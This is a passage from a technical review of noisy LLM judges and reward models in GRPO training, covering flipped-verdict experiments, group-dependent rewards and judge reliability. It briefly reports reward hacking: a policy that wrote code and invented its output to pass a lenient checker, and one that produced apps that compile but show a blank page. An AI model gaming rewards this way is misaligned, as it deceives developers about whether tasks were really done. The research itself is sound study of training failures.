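Training can also make a judge less sensitive to the order of the options. Vu and colleagues trained Gemma-4-E4B on each question with its options in every rotated order. Its accuracy on papers it hadn't seen rose from 50.4% to 61.0%, and its preference for the last option fell.

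### Larger sets and subtle faults

The rollouts in a group may differ only in one weak step or unsupported claim. To test whether a judge can detect such a difference, *Time to REFLECT* (2026) inserts a single fault into a research agent's report or record of work and checks whether the judge prefers the original. It defines three tests, in which the judge scores the two versions separately, compares them directly, or picks the original from a set that also contains several faulty versions.

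When scoring reports separately, even strong judges often failed to score the original above the faulty version. GPT-5.3-Codex scored the original higher in 47.5% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35.0%. These figures are below 50% because the test counts a tie as a failure, so they don't mean that the judges preferred the faulty versions. Ties are still a weakness of pointwise scoring, because in training they would give the faulty report the same reward as the original.

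The share of correct choices should fall as the set grows, even if the judge estimates the quality of each report just as accurately. Suppose each estimate is the report's true quality plus normal noise, and the original is better than each alternative by one standard deviation of that noise. The judge would then pick the original 76% of the time from two reports, 55% from four and 39% from eight, because each extra report is another chance for noise to place an alternative above the original. Only a steeper fall would show that putting more reports in one call makes the judge's estimates less accurate.

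### What GRPO optimises when rewards depend on the group

With pointwise scoring, a rollout's reward doesn't depend on what else the model happened to sample. Win rates and joint rankings break this assumption. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* proves that subtracting the group's mean then changes the objective. The average update favours

$$\text{own}(y)-\frac{1}{G-1}\,\text{ext}(y)$$

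where own(y) is the expected reward of rollout y and ext(y) is the total expected reward of the other rollouts in its group when y is present. GRPO therefore rewards a rollout for lowering the scores of the others. (The proof covers the version without division by the standard deviation.)

This matters little for win rates. The win rates in a group always add up to G/2, so ext(y) is G/2 minus own(y). Substituting this gives own(y) multiplied by G/(G − 1), minus a constant that has no effect. In a group of eight, the update is 14% larger but points in the same direction, towards outputs that beat the model's current ones.

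The average win rate is always one half, so it can't show whether the model is improving, which is why Yang and colleagues relied on separate evaluations. The judge's preferences may also be circular. If it prefers a short answer to a detailed one, a detailed answer to a well-formatted one, and a well-formatted answer to a short one, no answer is best, and training can keep moving between the three. If the preferences follow a consistent scale of quality, better answers have higher win rates and this cycling doesn't happen.

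The objection is much stronger if the developer also wants variety. If the reward includes a bonus for differing from the other rollouts in the group, an unusual rollout raises the others' bonuses as well as its own. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the others' gains reduce the unusual rollout's advantage. The bonus keeps only 3/7 of its intended weight in groups of eight, 1/3 in groups of four, and none in groups of two. Telling a judge that sees the whole group to mark down repeated ideas could have a similar effect, so a developer shouldn't expect that instruction to preserve variety fully.

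### The case for pointwise scoring

Joint ranking needs only one call, but this saves less than it seems because the judge still has to read every rollout. Suppose the instructions and prompt take 2,000 tokens, each rollout takes 3,000, and the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached text. If the shared text is already in the cache, the input for a group of eight costs as much as this many uncached tokens:

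| Method | Input cost in tokens |
|---|---|
| Joint ranking | 24,200 |
| Pointwise scoring | 25,600 |
| One tournament with four per call | 36,600 |
| One tournament in pairs | 43,400 |
| Every pair once | 173,600 |

Joint ranking costs only about 5% less than pointwise scoring, although it may save more on output if the judge writes one explanation instead of eight. Comparing every pair costs nearly seven times as much as pointwise scoring, so a fair test should give pointwise scoring the same budget as pairwise comparison. Averaging seven pointwise calls would raise a reliability of 0.50 to about 0.87, by the Spearman–Brown formula. Comparison has the clearest advantage when a judge gives two different rollouts the same score on every call, because averaging wouldn't help there.

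Pointwise scoring is also easier to run. The judge can score each rollout as soon as it finishes, whereas joint ranking has to wait for the slowest one. A malformed judge reply affects one rollout instead of the whole group. Joint ranking also has to fit the whole group into one prompt, which may not be possible with eight long agent records.

The number of calls doesn't predict running time well either. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training took an average of 11.5 hours with pointwise rewards and 59.7 hours with one pairwise tournament, although the tournament needed seven calls per prompt and pointwise scoring needed eight. Each repeat of the tournament added only three to five hours, so most of the difference probably comes from something other than the number of calls, such as longer reports or waiting between rounds.

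### Testing the number of rollouts per call

Yang and colleagues varied the number of reports per call, but they measured the trained models, not how well the judge ranked each group. The batch-size test on stored rollouts can measure the ranking directly if each call contains only rollouts or images of one prompt. A developer could take 200 groups of eight rollouts from the model in training. For k = 1, 2, 4 and 8, they could split each group at random into calls of k rollouts and have the judge score each rollout from 0 to 100. One pass through all four sizes takes 15 calls per group, or 3,000 in total.

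As before, the test needs a second pass with new splits and orders, and a third that repeats the first exactly. With 200 groups, the standard error of the within-group reliability for each k would be at most about 0.03, small enough to detect a change from 0.50 to 0.60. The developer should also record the average score at each position.

The same data can test the shared-shift model. When all eight rollouts are in one call, the variance of the average score across repeated calls estimates σ_c² plus one eighth of the variance of the rollout-specific noise. Pointwise scoring can't separate the two kinds of noise, because each call produces only one score.

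When a judge scores a grid of images, it should also score each image alone, shrunk to the size of a grid cell. If reliability falls on the small single images, the problem is lost detail, and attaching the images separately at full size may solve it. If reliability falls only on the grid, the likely cause is crowding or position.

A judge that sees all the images together may reliably pick the most polished one, so experts should also rank about 100 of the groups without seeing the judge's scores. The developer can then compare their rankings with the judge's for each k.

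## Whether more reliable judges train better policies

Judge noise makes individual advantages less accurate, but a training run combines many thousands of them, so the noise might hardly affect the finished model, called the policy. Experiments with artificial noise partly support this. However, some perfectly repeatable rewards have produced very bad policies.

### The averaging argument

The argument has four premises:

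1. The judge's errors average zero for every rollout, whatever the rollout contains.
2. Errors in different groups are independent of one another.
3. Converting scores into advantages doesn't turn these errors into a consistent push.
4. Real differences between rollouts stay large enough, and training lasts long enough, for the signal to outgrow the noise.

If all four hold, the useful part of the total update to the model grows in proportion to the number of groups, while the random part grows only with the square root of that number. Noise then slows learning without changing its direction. A judge with a reliability of 0.5 needs about twice as many rollouts as a noiseless judge for equally precise updates, so a developer could make up for the noise with more compute. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their equation for the share of wrong answers.

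Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, makes a stronger claim about right-or-wrong verdicts. If a judge flips each verdict with probability ε, the average reward is

$$\mathrm{E}[r]=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\eta+\varepsilon$$

where η is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Hou argues that GRPO cancels both the added ε and the factor 1 − 2ε, so only random variation remains. The added ε does cancel, but the factor doesn't. By Rad and colleagues' formula for the gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers, J/σ(p), flipping 10% of verdicts lowers the gap from 2 to 1.6 when half the answers are correct.

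### Training on flipped verdicts

In the most direct test, a researcher takes a program that checks answers correctly and flips its verdicts at a chosen rate. Nothing else changes, so with enough repeated training runs the researcher can attribute any difference in the policy to the noise.

Hou trained OLMo-2 1B this way on the school maths problems in GSM8K, and Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three tests each. The table shows the improvement from training with noisy verdicts as a share of the improvement from training with correct ones. The reliabilities are calculated as if half the answers were right.

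| Model | Errors added | Reliability | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 10% of verdicts flipped | 0.64 | 91% and 106% (two runs) |
| OLMo-2 1B | 30% of verdicts flipped | 0.16 | 61% and 83% (two runs) |
| Qwen3 8B | Test results inverted for 10% of rollouts | 0.64 | 95% (two runs) |
| GLM4 9B | Test results inverted for 10% of rollouts | 0.64 | 82% (one run) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20% of wrong answers pass, 10% of correct ones fail | 0.49 | 73% (five runs) |
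| Qwen2.5-3B | 70% of correct answers fail | 0.18 | 40% (five runs) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70% of wrong answers pass | 0.18 | 23% (five runs) |

Noise reduced the improvement in most of these runs, but by much less than it reduced reliability. With 30% of verdicts flipped, two scorings of the same answers would correlate at only 0.16, yet Hou's models kept most of their improvement. Hou measured these two runs at an earlier step and on different questions from the runs with 10% flips. Training with correct verdicts was already close to its plateau, so a delay made little difference.

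The last two rows have the same reliability in theory, but not in the run. Only 12.8% of the model's answers to the validation problems were correct before training. The judge that fails 70% of correct answers passes only correct ones, but at that accuracy about 83% of the answers the other judge passes are wrong.

#### Budgets and penalties

Rad and colleagues stopped after two passes through their training problems. Accuracy was 20.8% with correct verdicts and 18.6% with the mildest noise, and they don't claim to know whether the gap would have closed with more training. Even if noise only slows learning, a developer with a fixed budget ends up with a worse policy.

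A penalty for drifting from the starting model can make the loss permanent. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the reward's effect balances the penalty's, and noise in the judge's verdicts weakens only the reward's effect. Suppose half the starting model's answers to a prompt are wrong, and the reward has ten times the penalty's weight in their equation. The share of wrong answers then settles at about 7% with a perfect judge and 15% with one that flips 20% of its verdicts.

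Noisy verdicts can also damage other abilities. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on them without a correction lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a science test, from 73.9 to 43.9. Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite this result in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies.

#### Training and selection

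Hou also used the flipped verdicts to select answers, with 32 samples for each of 512 questions. Accuracy was 20.9% when choosing at random, 77.2% with a perfect checker, and 53.1% with a checker that had 10% of its verdicts flipped. Selection with the flipped verdicts kept only 57% of the possible gain over random choice, whereas training with the same flips lost almost nothing. If only one of the 32 answers is correct, the noisy checker will accept about three wrong ones, and a bad selection can't be corrected later. This supports the earlier suggestion that a judge too noisy for best-of-N selection may still be useful in training.

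#### A problem with Qwen models

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a maths benchmark, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still disagree about why the Qwen model improved, and one explanation is that it had already seen the test questions. A model that improves with random rewards can make training look more tolerant of noise than it is. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Hou's results with OLMo are therefore useful despite the small model and few runs.

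### Flipping a whole group or reordering it

The best-known results from Plesner and colleagues come from a different kind of noise. Each time a prompt came up, they inverted the test results of all sixteen rollouts together with probability p. In a group without formatting penalties, this reverses the sign of every advantage:

$$A'=\begin{cases}A & \text{with probability } 1-p\\ -A & \text{with probability } p\end{cases}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{E}[A']=(1-2p)\,A$$

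When p is 30%, seven groups push the model in the right direction for every three that push it in the wrong direction. The net push is still in the right direction, but it is 40% of its usual size.

| Groups inverted | Average validation score late in training, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|
| None | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.355 |

The score is the average share of tests passed, minus a penalty for answers without a code block. Each figure averages four to six runs. The 95% interval for the effect of 20% noise extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The noise never altered the formatting penalty, so even a model trained with 50% noise could learn to format its answers properly.

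Plesner and colleagues also tried whole-group inversion on graduate-level science questions, as a preliminary check. They trained Qwen3 8B on 250 questions from GPQA and tested it on the 198 in GPQA Diamond. The model scored 0.540 before training. Its best score was 0.600 after training without noise, 0.604 with 5% noise and 0.603 with 30%. The difference between 0.600 and 0.603 is less than one question, but the improvement from training is only about twelve questions. Each trained score comes from the best checkpoint of a single run, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate loss from noise.

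#### Which kind resembles a judge

A language-model judge that scores each rollout in a separate call makes a separate random error on each one, and these errors reorder the group. It has no mechanism for inverting all sixteen scores at once. A judge that ranks the group in one call could invert the whole ranking by confusing best with worst, but this is presumably rare. The earlier table, where the noise affected rollouts individually, is therefore a better guide to judge noise.

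Inverting whole groups and inverting individual rollouts both give a reliability of 0.64 at 10% noise in a group where half the rollouts are correct, but they affected training differently. Without noise, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B both ended at 0.884. With inverted groups, Qwen3 8B ended at 0.883 and GLM4 9B at 0.895. With individually inverted rollouts, they ended at 0.863 and 0.835. Flipping single test results, which resembles a judge making random errors on separate rubric criteria, gave 0.852 for Qwen3 8B and 0.864 for GLM4 9B.

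Groups in which every answer is right probably explain part of the difference. If all the scores in such a group are inverted together, they stay tied and training ignores the group. Inverting each rollout's score with 10% probability changes at least one of the sixteen scores in 81% of these groups, and GRPO then penalises correct answers. These groups become more common as the model improves. However, each model had only one or two runs with individually inverted rollouts, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

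### Errors that depend on what the rollout contains

The first premise fails if the judge consistently overrates certain rollouts, which the overall error rate doesn't show. Xin found that the most common checking errors, over whitespace and punctuation, were not the ones most strongly correlated within groups.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B with DAPO on sums of decimal numbers, adding various errors to an exact checker. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. A checker that rejected correct answers in a common format also mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid that format.

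Accepting wrong answers that contained a particular word was much more harmful. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with the exact checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". The model put "Certainly" in front of mostly sound reasoning, but when the word was "python", it wrote code and then made up the output.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. If S is the set of rollouts that contain the word and A* is the advantage under a perfect checker, it is

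$$C=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}A_i^*$$

A positive C means that rollouts with the phrase are usually better than the rest of their group. If C is positive for a rewarded phrase, accuracy tends to level off too early, because training rewards the phrase even when the answer is wrong. If C is negative, accuracy tends to collapse when the phrase is common before training, but a rare phrase usually disappears before it does any harm.

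The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Accuracy leveled off when the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct one. Accepting such answers on only one side of the correct one halved the range of accepted errors but gave a worse result, because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate.

All of these checkers would have a reliability of 1 in a re-scoring test. Hou's experiment directly compares noise with a repeatable error. Models trained on a noise-free reward that checked only the answer's format kept just 30% and 16% of the possible improvement, far less than models trained with 10% of verdicts flipped.

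Wrong reference answers are another repeatable error. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. Zhu and Kang attribute an earlier claim of robustness mainly to correct answers that remained among the supposedly wrong ones.

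### Zero-mean errors after normalisation

The third premise can fail even if every score is right on average. Plesner and colleagues point out that equal expected rewards don't imply equal expected advantages, because GRPO normalises each set of scores separately.

Suppose eight rollouts all deserve a 7, and the judge always gives seven of them a 7. The eighth cites an obscure source. The judge gives it an 8 on seven calls out of eight, and on the remaining call it mistakes the source for a fabrication and gives a 0. The average score is still 7. But whenever one rollout differs from seven tied ones, its advantage is +2.65 or −2.65, however large the gap. The eighth rollout's average advantage is therefore

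$$\tfrac78\times 2.65-\tfrac18\times 2.65=+1.98$$

so training would encourage obscure citations even though the judge doesn't overrate them on average. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the average would be zero. The problem arises only when the judge's errors are distributed differently for different rollouts. If all eight had the same error distribution, each would have an average advantage of zero.

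### When the rollouts become alike

As a model improves, its answers to a prompt may become more similar. The within-group signal then shrinks while the judge's noise may stay the same, so a judge that was reliable enough at the start can become unreliable. Training longer does little to help because each additional group provides less information.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse a noiseless version of this problem. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

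$$\left(\text{average within-prompt reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result holds even if the reward model ranks every pair of outputs correctly.

They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the others in its group but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. One reward model ranked all outputs perfectly but gave them very similar scores, and the policy improved more slowly with it than with several less accurate reward models. If a judge had no noise and compressed its scores evenly, GRPO's division would undo the compression. With a noisy judge, the division also enlarges the noise, so the size of the real score differences relative to the noise still matters.

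### Changing the judge

Experiments with real judges are more realistic than flipped verdicts but harder to interpret, because two judges usually differ in several ways.

Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a judge that predicted whether each test would pass. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the Qwen3 8B policy peaked at 0.871 and ended at 0.869. With the smaller Qwen3-4B as the judge, the policy peaked at 0.704 early in training and fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges ran at temperature 0, so they probably differed mainly in the mistakes they made repeatedly, not in noise. Each result comes from one run.

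A cleaner design keeps the same judge and changes only the number of calls per rollout. Patel and colleagues did this in the experiment described earlier, and going from one call to sixteen raised the policy's win rate only slightly. This fits the flipped-verdict results, in which large changes in reliability often had small effects on the policy. Repeating the tournaments in *Tournament-GRPO* also reduced noise without changing the judge, but the results varied too much between single runs to show a trend.

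#### The screenshot judge in BoT-GRPO

Yang, Xiao and colleagues (*BoT-GRPO*, 2026) trained small models to write web apps in React, a framework for building web pages. Their method gives each token its own reward, so training can penalise the lines responsible for a fault. In one experiment, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored a screenshot of the app and named up to three lines of code that had made it worse.

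In the one-turn version, the judge received the screenshot and the code together, although it was instructed to base the score only on the screenshot. In the two-turn version, it scored the screenshot first and received the code in a second call, after the score was fixed. Yang and colleagues measured how far the compile rate, the share of apps that compile and display without errors, fell from its peak to the end of training.

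| Line penalties from the screenshot judge | Fall in compile rate |
|---|---|
| One turn, full weight | 0.236 |
| One turn, weight reduced to 0.2 | 0.108 |
| Two turns | 0.020 |
| None (overall screenshot score only) | 0.050 |

The paper concludes that developers should give noisy line-level rewards less weight and reduce the judge's bias. But the experiment doesn't separate noise from bias. Reducing the weight shrinks both. The two-turn version stops the code from influencing the score, but it also gives the judge a simpler task in each call, which may reduce noise. The paper reports no repeated scoring of the same screenshot, so the amount of noise in each version is unknown. Averaging the scores from several one-turn calls would have reduced the noise and left the bias in place.

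The measure also has a weakness, because a run whose compile rate never rose would show no fall. With one run per version, the difference between 0.020 and 0.050 could be due to chance.

Another experiment in the paper shows that a repeatable reward isn't enough to train a good policy. Yang and colleagues trained a model with rewards from only a compiler and a program that checks code for common errors, which both give repeatable results. The compile rate reached about 74%, but the model had learned to write apps that compiled and displayed a blank page. Adding a language-model judge that read the code fixed this problem, even though such a judge is normally noisier than a compiler.

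### Predicting gains before training

If reliability matters in practice, judges or reward models that score better on reliability before training should produce better policies. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from flipped verdicts because the scorers also differ in other ways. Chen and colleagues remark that SNR predicted whether a reward would improve during Thomson's training, but this concerns the reward itself, which can also rise when a judge is consistently wrong.

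Razin and colleagues correlated several properties of learned reward models with the policy's improvement after one pass through the training prompts. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the measure of true quality.

| Property measured before training | Correlation with gain in training reward | Correlation with gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
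| Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' outputs | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Variance and overall accuracy, averaged | 0.68 | 0.94 |

These correlations cover only six reward models, including the artificial one with perfect accuracy and compressed scores. The other five rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own outputs, so the evidence that variance matters more than accuracy depends heavily on the artificial model. In a second experiment with public reward models, the model with the highest variance raised the training reward most but didn't produce the best policies, because it was inaccurate.

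*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports that its scores strongly predict performance in best-of-N selection. Performance in reinforcement learning also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of models, so the scores alone are a limited predictor of it.

Gupta and Joshi find that the accuracy of judges that give right-or-wrong verdicts, measured before training, only roughly predicts how much the policy improves. In one study, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another, training with a much more accurate answer checker produced a policy that scored only 0.8 points higher than training with a simpler checker.

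A judge's error rates can also change as the answers improve. Gupta and Joshi report that, in a test outside reinforcement learning, a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.
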